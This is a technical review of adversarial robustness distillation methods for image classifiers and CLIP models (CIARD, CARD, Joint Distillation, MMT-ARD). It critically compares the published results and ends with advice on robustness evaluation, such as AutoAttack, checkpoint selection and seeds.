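CIARD (Cyclic Iterative Adversarial Robustness Distillation) appeared at the computer-vision conference ICCV in October 2025. It keeps MTARD's two routed losses and subtracts a third term, the push loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),T_c(x)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),T_r(x')\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Push}\big(S(x'),T_c(x')\big)$$

The push loss uses only those images in the batch whose adversarial version $x'$ the clean teacher misclassifies. For these images it softens both outputs at a temperature of 4 and measures how far apart they are:

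$$\mathrm{Push}=\sum_k S^4_k(x')\log\frac{S^4_k(x')}{T^4_{c,k}(x')}$$

Because of the minus sign, training increases this distance. MTARD does not use the clean teacher on adversarial inputs, whereas CIARD trains the student to avoid that teacher's wrong answers on them. CIARD also uses the correct label, but only to decide which images count.

In the earlier three-class example, class 1 was correct, the clean teacher's label on the adversarial input was (0.02, 0.97, 0.01), and the student's output was (0.50, 0.35, 0.15). With $\lambda=1$, the push loss moves the student's logit for class 1 up by 0.038 and its logit for class 2 down by 0.057. The robust teacher's label moves each by 0.05 in the same directions, so the push loss roughly doubles the correction. But the push loss also raises the logit for class 3, which is also wrong, by 0.019. It steers the student away from one wrong answer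 without favouring the right one, so the student still needs the robust teacher to identify the correct class.

CIARD also changes the attack. MTARD looks for the perturbation that most increases the student's cross-entropy loss, while *CIARD* describes a search for the perturbation that makes the student and the clean teacher disagree most:

$$x'=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(T_c(x'),S(x')\big)$$

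An attack can create disagreement by fooling the student, or by fooling the clean teacher without changing the student's answer. The second is probably easier because the clean teacher has almost no resistance to attack. It would produce many mistakes for the push loss to use, but it would give the student less demanding training than MTARD's attack does. The algorithm in the supplement to *CIARD* uses MTARD's attack instead, so it isn't clear which attack produced the published results.

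### Retraining the robust teacher

CIARD freezes the robust teacher for the first 50 of 300 epochs. After that, each step also updates the teacher to classify the student's adversarial inputs correctly, by minimising $\mathrm{CE}(T_r(x'),y)$. CIARD justifies this iterative teacher training by arguing that as the student improves, its adversarial inputs increasingly fool a frozen robust teacher, which makes the teacher's labels worse.

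Some of this decline may not need fixing, since some uncertainty about the student's adversarial inputs is desirable in a robust teacher. Training on hard labels pushes the teacher towards the confident answers that Lee and Chung linked to memorisation. The size of this effect depends on the teacher's learning rate, which is 0.00001 in the paper and 0.01 in the supplement. The teacher may barely change at the lower rate, but it would be wise to track its entropy during training at the higher one.

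*CIARD* also reports that the clean teacher's robust accuracy rises during training, and attributes the rise to the push loss. The clean teacher is frozen, so it can't have become more robust. More likely, the student's adversarial inputs fool the teacher less often once the student no longer shares the teacher's mistakes. In a run with teacher retraining but no push loss, the clean teacher's accuracy on these inputs fell, which fits this explanation.

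Retraining the teacher after epoch 50 raises the time per epoch from 111 to 141 seconds on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. A full run would take about 11.3 hours instead of 9.3.

### How much CIARD improves on B-MTARD

The ablation in *CIARD* uses a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 and 20-step PGD.

| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no retraining, no push loss | 87.76% | 53.84% | 70.80% |
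| retraining only | 88.63% | 54.03% | 71.30% |
| retraining and push loss | 88.86% | 54.54% | 71.70% |

Retraining the robust teacher mostly improved clean accuracy, which is odd because the step was meant to keep that teacher robust. The push loss mostly improved robustness. The table has no result for the push loss alone, so it can't show whether that loss needs the retrained teacher. Together the two changes add 1.10 points of clean accuracy and 0.70 points of PGD accuracy, which is small enough that part of the gain could be random variation between runs.

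These gains are also measured against a version close to plain MTARD, and B-MTARD is a stronger baseline. The table shows CIARD's accuracy minus B-MTARD's, in percentage points, with PGD at a step size of 2/255.

| Student and dataset | Clean | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +0.67 | +0.02 | +0.73 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | +0.42 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | +0.65 | −0.45 | −1.02 |
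| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | +0.59 | −1.45 | −0.96 |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | +0.61 | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | +0.07 | −0.20 | +0.12 |

CIARD raises clean accuracy in all six cases, by less than a point each time. Robustness is about the same on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, apart from the CW gain for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, CIARD gains about 0.6 points of clean accuracy but loses 0.45 to 1.45 points of robustness, which looks more like a different trade-off than a better method.

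These numbers are far smaller than the average gains in the abstract of *CIARD*, which are 5.87 points in clean accuracy and 3.53 points in robustness. The abstract doesn't name the methods it compares against, but CIARD's average clean gain over all nine methods in its tables, for both students and both CIFAR datasets, is 6.0 points. The 5.87 is therefore probably a similar average, and seven of the nine methods have no clean teacher. The same calculation for PGD with a step of 2/255 gives a loss of 0.8 points, so the 3.53 must come from other attacks or a different way of counting.

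CIARD does better under AutoAttack, the strongest test in either paper. The supplement to *CIARD* reports AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10 only. CIARD's ResNet-18 student reaches 88.87% clean and 48.88% AutoAttack accuracy, against 88.20% and 47.44% for B-MTARD, and the CW result also favors CIARD. Its MobileNetV2 student is 1.73 points more robust than B-MTARD's but 0.19 points less accurate on clean images. The MobileNetV2 student's clean accuracy here is 88.90%, but the other CIARD tables give 89.51%, so the figures probably come from different runs or checkpoints. RSLAD, which has no clean teacher, is the most robust method in the comparison for both students.

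The push loss weight $\lambda$ gives some control over the trade-off. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the ResNet-18 student's clean accuracy from 89.06% to 88.60% and raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 48.48% to 49.25%. All three settings tested dominate B-MTARD. The sweep keeps the loss weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 1, whereas the supplement's algorithm starts both at 0.5 and adapts them as MTARD does, yet the $\lambda=1$ row matches the main results exactly. Anyone reproducing CIARD should check the attack, the teacher's learning rate and the loss weights in the released code.

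### CARD: refining the teacher after distillation

CIARD trains the robust teacher and the student at the same time, so each learns from a model that keeps changing. *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains them separately in a three-stage method with one robust teacher and no clean teacher.

1. The student learns from the frozen robust teacher with an existing method. Their main choice is AdaAD, which attacks the student by looking for inputs where it disagrees with the teacher.
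2. The student is now frozen, and the teacher learns from it.
3. The refined teacher is frozen in turn, and the same student continues training with the original loss.

The second stage is the unusual one, since the teacher is the stronger model and could pick up the student's mistakes. Li and colleagues reduce this risk with what they call inverse adversarial examples. Instead of looking for the perturbation that raises the student's loss most, they look for the one that lowers it most, and use the student's output there as the label for the clean image. The teacher then minimises

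$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),S(x)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x),S(x_{\mathrm{inv}})\big)$$

where $x_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is the inverse adversarial example and $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the perturbed image on which the teacher's output differs most from the student's output on the clean image. The inverse example can't have a higher loss than the clean image if the search is exact, because the search could always choose no perturbation. It can still be misclassified, though, and the first term uses the student's ordinary clean prediction without any such help. Li and colleagues derive a sufficient condition under which the teacher keeps its correct prediction on an image after this training.

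Unlike CIARD, CARD gives the teacher soft labels, which should make overconfidence less likely. CARD improved robustness over the base methods in most settings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of Tiny ImageNet, while clean accuracy generally held steady. A two-teacher method could use the same procedure to refine its robust teacher, but this would need a new experiment.

The same group has also tried to get better labels from a robust teacher without changing it. In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) jointly search for two perturbed versions of each image. One is meant to fool the student, while the other must give the teacher a cross-entropy loss no higher than the clean image does, so that the teacher's label for it is at least as good by that measure. They report more robust students on both CIFAR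 datasets. This method could replace part of what a clean teacher provides, since both aim to give the student a better label from somewhere near the clean image.

### Double and Joint Distillation: matching features as well as labels

Takahashi and colleagues leave both teachers frozen and add a second channel between teacher and student. They build on IBD, whose name comes from the information bottleneck principle. The principle is that a network's internal representation $Z$ of an input $X$ should keep what helps predict the label $Y$ and discard the rest, which means maximising

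$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(X;Z)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. It is hard to compute for a deep network, so IBD replaces both terms with distillation losses. It uses soft labels from a robust teacher in place of $I(Z;Y)$, and a penalty on the difference between the teacher's and student's features in place of $I(X;Z)$.

Their first design, Double Distillation, routes labels as MTARD does but takes features only from the robust teacher:

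$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x),T_c(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x'),T_r(x')\big)+\beta\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\big\|F_r^i(x')-F_S^j(x')\big\|^2$$

$F_r^i$ and $F_S^j$ are the outputs of the robust teacher's layer $i$ and the student's layer $j$, after a transformation that makes them comparable. The two networks have different numbers of layers, so their layers don't pair up naturally. The attention matrix $A$ therefore has a weight for each pair of layers, learned during training. A large $A_{ij}$ means that the student's layer $j$ should closely match the teacher's layer $i$.

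Joint Distillation keeps the two label terms and takes features from both teachers, with a separate attention matrix for each:

$$\beta\Big[(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}A^c_{ij}\big\|F_c^i(x)-F_S^j(x)\big\|^2+\alpha\sum_{i,j}A^r_{ij}\big\|F_r^i(x')-F_S^j(x')\big\|^2\Big]$$

With their settings of $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.8$, the clean teacher's features have a weight of 0.08 and the robust teacher's 0.72. This may be why the two designs perform almost identically.

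The attention weights depend strongly on regularisation, the penalty on large weights. When Takahashi and colleagues applied it to every trained parameter, all the attention weights converged to the same value within about a dozen epochs. Each student layer then had to match all the teacher's layers equally, which amounts to matching their average. The researchers tested whether the module was useful by removing it.

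| Method | Attention module | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | yes | 83.25% | 51.81% |
| IBD | no | 83.25% | 51.93% |
| Double Distillation | yes | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| Double Distillation | no | 84.38% | 51.22% |
| Joint Distillation | yes | 84.02% | 51.89% |
| Joint Distillation | no | 84.04% | 51.36% |

In Takahashi and colleagues' table, removing the module lowers AutoAttack accuracy by about half a point for both two-teacher methods. Clean accuracy rises by 0.30 points for Double Distillation and is essentially unchanged for Joint Distillation, although the paper says that it falls for both. At most, the module shifts a little accuracy from clean inputs to adversarial ones, and it has to do so in the first few epochs.

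Their other setup left the distillation module and the student's bias terms unregularised and used 20 PGD steps in training instead of ten. The weights then concentrated on a few pairs of layers, and the clean teacher's attention focused on the student's second layer. This is closer to what an attention matrix is supposed to do, but it didn't help. Joint Distillation reached 84.38% clean accuracy, slightly higher than before, and 51.39% AutoAttack accuracy, slightly lower.

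When Takahashi and colleagues added B-MTARD's balancing and lost robustness, they used a different temperature rule from the original. Theirs moves each teacher's entropy towards the student's instead of towards the other teacher's:

$$\tau_c\leftarrow\tau_c-0.001\,\mathrm{sign}\big(H(T_c(x))-H(S(x))\big)$$

An uncertain student therefore gets softer labels, which train it to stay uncertain. Balanced Joint Distillation reached 86.77% clean accuracy but only 47.14% under AutoAttack. This suggests that the balance of teachers matters a lot in their method, but it is weaker evidence against B-MTARD's own rule than it first appears.

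Training takes 260 minutes for IBD and about 390 minutes for the two-teacher methods. The parameter count rises from 68.2 million to 115.4 million, almost entirely because of the clean teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 with 46 million parameters. The deployed student is no larger. Double Distillation needs only the clean teacher's labels, so storing them in advance would probably remove most of the extra training time. Joint Distillation also needs the clean teacher's features, which take far more space to store. Since the two methods score about the same, Double Distillation seems the better choice.

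### MMT-ARD: two teachers for a vision-language model

CLIP, the model behind many vision-language systems, has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "This is a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This lets it recognize classes without labelled examples of them, which is called zero-shot classification. Small perturbations fool it as easily as they fool other networks.

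*MMT-ARD* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses two teachers to distil robustness into smaller CLIP models. The robust teacher is an adversarially fine-tuned ViT-L-14, a large vision transformer, and the clean teacher is a ViT-L-14 without that fine-tuning. As in MTARD, the clean teacher guides the student on clean images and the robust teacher guides it on adversarial ones. The attack needs no class labels because it searches for the perturbation that moves the model's image vector furthest from its original position.

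The new part is a separate balance for each image. Let $c_r$ and $c_c$ be the highest class probabilities that the robust and clean teachers give. The weight of the robust teacher is

$$w_r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(\rho-\tau)}},\qquad \rho=\frac{c_r}{c_c+10^{-5}}$$

and the clean teacher gets $1-w_r$. In this formula, $\tau$ is an offset and not a temperature, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the weight responds.

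Suppose the robust teacher's top probability is 55% and the clean teacher's is 98%, so $\rho$ is 0.56. With $\lambda=5$ and $\tau=1$, the robust teacher would get 10% of the weight. Robust models are usually less confident than normal ones, so a useful $\tau$ has to be well below 1. In this example, a $\tau$ of about 0.2 would give the robust teacher 86% of the weight.

Unlike DARHT's weights, these increase with a teacher's confidence, even when the teacher is wrong. On images the student can't learn, a confident robust teacher would get more weight than an uncertain one, whereas Lee and Chung's results support the opposite. Lee and Chung trained much smaller networks from scratch, so the problem may not arise with CLIP.

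The main experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compare MMT-ARD with a student taught only by the robust teacher. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices without changing the original weights.

| Student | Clean, robust teacher only | Clean, MMT-ARD | PGD at 1/255, robust teacher only | PGD at 1/255, MMT-ARD | PGD at 4/255, robust teacher only | PGD at 4/255, MMT-ARD |
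|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 61.84% | 63.48% | 49.00% | 49.34% | 13.76% | 12.92% |
| ViT-B-32 with LoRA | 43.24% | 45.76% | 22.46% | 23.06% | 0.74% | 0.62% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.92% | 46.56% | 23.92% | 25.36% | 1.28% | 1.46% |
| ResNet-101 | 45.84% | 49.48% | 20.44% | 27.30% | 0.62% | 1.62% |

The second teacher adds 1.6 to 3.6 points of clean accuracy. At the smallest perturbation limit, all four students are also more robust. The large gain for ResNet-101 may be partly due to a weak baseline, since the single-teacher ResNet-101 is less robust than the smaller ResNet-50. At 4/255, the ViT-B-32 student is slightly less robust than its baseline, and the other students have almost no robustness with one teacher or two. Robustness was measured with PGD, not AutoAttack.

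The abstract of *MMT-ARD* again reports larger gains than the tables. It reports a 4.32-point rise in robust accuracy on ViT-B-32, which the text gives as an increase from 45.02% to 49.34%. The table's baseline is 49.00%, so the gain there is 0.34 points. The reported gain in zero-shot accuracy is 3.5 points, but the table shows a gain of 0.7 points at 1/255 (26.40% to 27.10%). The abstract also mentions a 2.3-fold improvement in training efficiency, but none of the tables contains training times.

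The sweep over fixed loss weights gives a more useful result. The robust accuracies below match those at a limit of 2/255 in the main experiment.

| Robust-to-clean weight ratio | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| robust teacher only | 61.96% | 34.56% |
| 23 (7 : 0.3) | 62.88% | 34.60% |
| 7 (3.5 : 0.5) | 63.74% | 34.44% |
| 6 (3 : 0.5) | 63.88% | 34.42% |
| 4 (2 : 0.5) | 68.72% | 21.84% |
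| 3 (3 : 1) | 69.88% | 18.76% |
| 2 (1 : 0.5) | 71.26% | 16.18% |
| 1 (0.5 : 0.5) | 72.14% | 11.54% |
| confidence-based (MMT-ARD) | 63.48% | 34.78% |

When the robust teacher has at least six times the clean teacher's weight, the clean teacher adds one to two points of clean accuracy and barely reduces robustness. Lowering the ratio from 6 to 4 reduces robust accuracy by more than 12 points. Equal weights therefore look like a poor default outside the CIFAR experiments of Zhao and colleagues. Adding an adaptive normalisation loss, apparently similar to MTARD's, to the equal-weight version raised clean accuracy to 73.26% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.34%.

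The confidence-based weights beat a plain average of the two teachers' outputs, which reached 62.22% clean and 34.72% robust accuracy. But they perform about the same as the fixed ratio of 6, with 0.40 points less clean accuracy and 0.36 points more robust accuracy. So the evidence for using a second teacher is stronger than the evidence for weighting it separately for each image.

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the student's margin, the gap between its logit for the correct class and its highest other logit, under a perturbation of Euclidean size $\epsilon$:

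$$\text{student's margin at }x+\delta\ \ge\ \sum_m w_m\gamma_m(x)-2\Delta(x)-2L_S\epsilon$$

Here $\gamma_m$ is the margin of teacher $m$ on the clean image, $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the student's logits and the teachers' averaged logits, and $L_S$ limits how fast the student's logits can change with the input. The bound uses only the teachers' answers on the clean image, so two accurate, confident but non-robust teachers would satisfy it just as well, and it doesn't explain why one of the teachers should be robust. Any robustness has to come from a small $L_S$, which the attack during training is meant to produce. The theorem also concerns averaged logits and Euclidean distance, whereas MMT-ARD uses separate losses and limits the change to each pixel.

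### Other vision-language methods from 2026

CARE uses two models that teach each other while both are still training. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from two ways of making CLIP robust. The "alignment expert" learns to match adversarial images to the text for their class, and it works well on the classes it trained on. The "invariance expert" learns to keep an adversarial image's vector close to the original model's vector for the clean image, and it works better on new classes.

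Each expert also learns to match one of the other's outputs on clean images. The invariance expert copies the alignment expert's logits, and the alignment expert copies the invariance expert's image vectors. After every step, CARE blends the experts' weights into a third network, the one it finally keeps:

$$\theta\leftarrow\beta\theta+(1-\beta)\big[\gamma\theta_{\mathrm{align}}+(1-\gamma)\theta_{\mathrm{inv}}\big]$$

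Averaging weights works only if the two networks stay similar, so the experts need to copy each other. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which merging a clean expert with a robust one became unstable as the two drifted apart. That work solved the problem by periodically overwriting both experts with the merged network, which limits how much either can specialise. Both of CARE's experts train on adversarial inputs, so they probably differ less than a clean and a robust teacher would. CARE's merged model outperformed separately trained experts on image classification and other vision-language tasks.

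*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) presents a method that needs no robust teacher. Its visual branch trains CLIP's image network so that its features for an adversarial image match the frozen original network's features for the clean image. This is close to the fixed version of Cui and colleagues' method, with the original CLIP as the clean model. The image network is fine-tuned only once and can then replace the original in larger systems such as LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures.

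## Measuring accuracy and robustness together

Papers on two-teacher training often rank students by a single score that combines clean and robust accuracy. The ranking depends on how the score combines the two and which attack was used to measure robust accuracy. When the same students are compared on CIFAR-10, the two-teacher method B-MTARD beats the single-teacher method RSLAD on one common score and loses to it on another.

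### Two common scores

Zhao and colleagues use weighted robust accuracy in both of their papers. If $C$ is clean accuracy, $R$ is robust accuracy and $w$ is the weight on clean accuracy, the score is

$$W=wC+(1-w)R$$

They set $w$ to 0.5, which gives the plain average. $W$ is the expected accuracy if a share $w$ of the inputs is unaltered and an attacker perturbs the rest, so equal weights correspond to attackers perturbing half of the inputs.

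The main alternative is the harmonic mean:

$$H=\frac{2CR}{C+R}$$

*On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) calls this the Harmonic Robustness Score and prefers it because it is more sensitive when one of the two accuracies is very low. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, call the same formula the Natural-Robustness Ratio, although it isn't a ratio of the two accuracies. Takahashi and colleagues chose the formula because it penalises models that give up robustness to raise clean accuracy.

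With $M$ for the plain average, the harmonic mean can be rewritten as

$$H=M-\frac{(C-R)^2}{4M}$$

So it is the average minus a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the two accuracies. The table shows both scores for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Gap penalty | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
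| normal | 94.57% | 0% | 47.29 | 47.29 | 0 |
| RSLAD | 83.99% | 50.98% | 67.49 | 4.04 | 63.45 |
| B-MTARD | 88.20% | 47.44% | 67.82 | 6.12 | 61.70 |

B-MTARD leads by 0.33 points on weighted accuracy, and RSLAD leads by 1.75 points on the harmonic mean.

### The weight at which the ranking flips

B-MTARD has 4.21 points more clean accuracy than RSLAD and 3.54 points less robust accuracy. It therefore has the higher weighted accuracy when

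$$4.21\,w>3.54\,(1-w),\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad w>\frac{3.54}{4.21+3.54}\approx0.46$$

If $w$ is the weight given to clean accuracy, RSLAD is the best of the three networks at $w = 0.45$, and B-MTARD is the best from $w = 0.5$ to $w = 0.88$. Above 0.88, the normally trained network is better than B-MTARD.

Real systems probably face attacks on far fewer than half of their inputs. If 5% of inputs were attacked, the normal network would have the highest expected accuracy, 89.8% against 86.2% for B-MTARD. But a successful attack may do more harm than an ordinary mistake. At that attack rate, B-MTARD has the lowest expected harm of the three if a mistake on an attacked input is between about 2.6 and 22.6 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary one. Below that range the normal network is best, and above it RSLAD is. A user can at least estimate the attack rate and the relative harm,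 which is harder to do for the harmonic mean.

For small changes in the harmonic mean, one point of robust accuracy counts as much as $(C/R)^2$ points of clean accuracy, or about 2.7 points for the RSLAD student. B-MTARD gains only 1.2 points of clean accuracy for each point of robustness it loses relative to RSLAD, so its harmonic mean is lower. The value of $(C/R)^2$ also changes with the dataset. In Takahashi and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, RSLAD has 58.05% clean and 28.39% AutoAttack accuracy, so the value is about 4.2. The harmonic mean thus favours robustness more heavily on harder datasets, whether or not the user cares more about robustness there. A weighted harmonic mean, $1/(w/C+(1-w)/R)$, would rank B-MTARD above RSLAD on CIFAR-10 only if clean accuracy had more than 72% of the weight. *On Adversarial Robustness* also allows unequal weights through a parameter $\beta$, but its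 results use $\beta = 1$.

The ranking flips at a weight of 0.46, uncomfortably close to the usual 0.5. The flip stays at 0.46 with the RSLAD results from Zi and colleagues' own paper (83.38% clean and 51.49% AutoAttack accuracy). Takahashi and colleagues, however, list B-MTARD at 89.52% and 45.12%, without explaining where those figures come from. Against the RSLAD student in their table, the flip moves to 0.51, and RSLAD has a slightly higher plain average, 67.45% to 67.32%.

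B-MTARD and RSLAD are roughly tied on the plain average, because B-MTARD's lead is about the same size as the standard error of its score, 0.34 points. This error is calculated from CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, each of which counts as 1 if the student classifies it correctly under attack, 0.5 if the student is right only on the unaltered version, and 0 otherwise. Testing both students on the same images cancels some of the error, but variation between training runs adds to it.

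### Weak attacks reward clean accuracy

The choice of attack can change the ranking even when the same score is used. The table compares MTARD with RSLAD. Its weakest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full permitted size.

| Attack | MTARD robust | RSLAD robust | MTARD weighted | RSLAD weighted | MTARD harmonic | RSLAD harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
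| FGSM | 61.20% | 60.41% | 74.28 | 72.20 | 71.98 | 70.27 |
| PGD, step 0.003 | 53.60% | 55.73% | 70.48 | 69.86 | 66.44 | 67.00 |
| PGD, step 2/255 | 50.73% | 53.94% | 69.05 | 68.97 | 64.19 | 65.69 |
| CW | 48.57% | 52.67% | 67.97 | 68.33 | 62.43 | 64.74 |
| AutoAttack | 46.18% | 50.98% | 66.77 | 67.49 | 60.42 | 63.45 |

MTARD has 3.37 points more clean accuracy in every row. Its plain average of clean and robust accuracy is higher under FGSM and both versions of PGD, where its deficit in robust accuracy is smaller than 3.37 points, but not under CW or AutoAttack. Its harmonic mean is higher only under FGSM.

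Let $C$ be a student's clean accuracy, and let $F$ be the share of test images that the student gets right until the attack changes them. Robust accuracy is then roughly $C-F$, and the plain average of the two accuracies is roughly $C-F/2$. A weaker attack makes $F$ smaller for every student, so the average moves towards clean accuracy. Students with a clean teacher gain most, because that teacher adds clean accuracy.

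The harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy still depends on which attack is used to measure robustness. Among the ten methods that Takahashi and colleagues compare on CIFAR-10, B-MTARD has the best harmonic mean under FGSM (72.07) and the worst under AutoAttack (60.00). In their own experiment, adding B-MTARD's balancing to Joint Distillation raised the harmonic mean from 70.59 to 71.54 under FGSM but lowered it from 64.16 to 61.09 under AutoAttack.

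Whether MTARD, which uses two teachers, is more robust than ARD, which uses one, depends on the attack. *CIARD* argues for two teachers using a table of clean and FGSM accuracy for MobileNetV2 students. MTARD beats ARD on both measures, with 89.26% against 83.43% on clean images and 57.84% against 57.03% under FGSM. Under CW, however, Zhao and colleagues report lower accuracy for the same MTARD student, at 43.42% against 48.96% for ARD.

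Square Attack can be even weaker than FGSM if it stops early. Its random search changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a mistake, so it needs many attempts. Zhao and colleagues limited it to 100 queries per image, whereas AutoAttack's version makes up to 5,000. The limited attack lowered the B-MTARD student's accuracy by only about 8 points, from about 88% to 79.82%, compared with about 41 points for AutoAttack.

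The largest gains in Zhao and colleagues' first paper also come from Square Attack. MTARD leads the next-best method by 4.97 points of weighted accuracy with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and by 6.87 points with a MobileNetV2. (For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the table repeats MTARD's CW result in the Square Attack row. The gain of 2.13 points stated in the text implies a robust accuracy of about 48.9%, not the printed 41.03%.)

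Zhao and colleagues justify using black-box attacks, which don't use the network's weights, by arguing that real attackers seldom have the weights. That is a fair point, but such an attacker could still send more than 100 queries. Their transfer tests, which craft each perturbation on the robust teacher and then apply it to the student, also understate what an attacker could do. MTARD keeps 65.17% accuracy in this test and RSLAD 63.90%. When PGD attacks the students directly, MTARD falls to 53.60% and RSLAD to 55.73%, which puts RSLAD ahead. Black-box results are a useful addition to AutoAttack, but a ranking based on them is weak evidence of which student is harder for a determined attacker to fool.

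### Checks for obfuscated gradients

A network has obfuscated gradients when its gradients don't help an attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. They may round to zero, as they can when the logits are very large, or change at random from one pass to the next. There are some standard warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than one that uses the weights.
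- Accuracy doesn't fall towards zero as the perturbation limit grows.

Zhao and colleagues include checks for obfuscated gradients in the B-MTARD paper. The published accuracies are enough to test for two signs of obfuscated gradients, and neither appears. In Takahashi and colleagues' table, B-MTARD has 60.31% accuracy under one-step FGSM and 50.91% under PGD, so more steps make the attack stronger. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the student has 79.82% accuracy under the black-box Square Attack and 51.68% under PGD, which uses the model's weights, so the white-box attack is stronger.

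The drop in robust accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack is also a useful check. It is 4.2 points for B-MTARD, 4.6 for MTARD and 3.0 for RSLAD, compared with 40 for Wang and Zhang's model, so the two-teacher students' robustness is probably real. PGD still overestimates their robustness slightly more than RSLAD's, and B-MTARD's lead over RSLAD on the plain average therefore shrinks from 0.97 points under PGD with a step of 2/255 to 0.33 under AutoAttack.

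To guard against the problem, RobustBench accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and don't run an optimisation loop at test time, according to a copy of its documentation on ecosyste.ms. MTARD and B-MTARD students satisfy the last two conditions because they are ordinary networks that don't use their teachers after training. DARHT's dropout at test time would break the rule against randomness. RobustBench also welcomes adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack warns that its robustness estimate may be too high.

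### Choosing the checkpoint

Adversarially trained networks often lose robust accuracy before training ends. The documentation for locuslab's *robust overfitting* code repository shows robust test error rising after the first cut in the learning rate. Training for one more epoch after that cut often gives the best result. Most papers therefore report the best checkpoint, or saved version of the network, which requires a rule for choosing it.

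For both their own methods and the baselines, Zhao and colleagues choose the checkpoint with the highest weighted robust accuracy, the same score they use to rank the methods. Neither paper names the attack used for the selection or mentions a separate validation set, so anyone reproducing the results should check the released code to see which images were used for the selection.

If those were the test images, the reported score is the highest of many noisy measurements and will be slightly too high. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent random error of 0.2 points. The best of the ten would look about 0.3 points better than it is, which is as large as B-MTARD's lead. The real effect is probably smaller because neighbouring checkpoints have similar errors on the same images. It also partly cancels if every method chooses its checkpoint this way,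 although methods whose accuracy fluctuates more will benefit more.

The rule for selecting a checkpoint also affects the trade-off a method appears to make. Late in training, a student's clean accuracy can keep rising while its robust accuracy falls. Selecting by the plain average of the two may then choose a later checkpoint than selecting by robust accuracy alone, and the method will appear to have higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy.

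Other papers select the checkpoint with one attack and use another for the final test. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) selects by accuracy under ten-step PGD, the attack it trains with, and reserves AutoAttack for the evaluation. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) selects by 20-step PGD, which is one of the two attacks it reports, so only its AutoAttack results are independent of the selection attack. Even with a different attack, if the checkpoint is selected on the test images, the final AutoAttack score still comes from images that influenced the choice.

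Tuning hyperparameters raises the same concern. In the supplement to their RSLAD paper, Zi and colleagues compare loss weights by robustness on the CIFAR-10 test set. Takahashi and colleagues compare each method in its best set-up and conclude that their two-teacher methods have a consistently higher harmonic mean than IBD, the single-teacher method they build on. Under AutoAttack, Joint Distillation scores 64.16 and IBD 63.96. But their appendix also tests IBD with a weight of 0.85 instead of 0.9 on the adversarial loss, and this small change raises its score to 64.19, removing the advantage.

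### A reporting checklist

1. **Both accuracies.** Report clean and robust accuracy for every student, and treat any combined score as an addition. If two methods trade one accuracy for the other, give the clean weight at which their ranking flips. Readers can then apply their own weight and catch mistakes. For example, the AutoAttack harmonic mean that Takahashi and colleagues print for RSLAD, 62.91, is the same as ARD's. RSLAD's accuracies give 63.67, which cuts Joint Distillation's lead over it from 1.25 points to 0.49.
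2. **AutoAttack.** Use the full AutoAttack ensemble for the main comparison, and state the perturbation limit. FGSM, PGD and black-box attacks are useful for detecting obfuscated gradients. Give the number of steps or queries for each.
3. **Last and best checkpoints.** Hold out some training images, choose the checkpoint by PGD accuracy on them, and run AutoAttack on the test set only after that. Report the last checkpoint too, since the difference shows how much the student overfits, which can depend heavily on the robust teacher.
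4. **Several seeds.** Train each method from scratch several times and report the mean and the spread. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* and *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* average three runs. That may not be enough for the gaps in this field. If a method's score had a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, three runs of each method would leave a standard error of about 0.24 points on the difference, too large to confirm a lead of 0.33.
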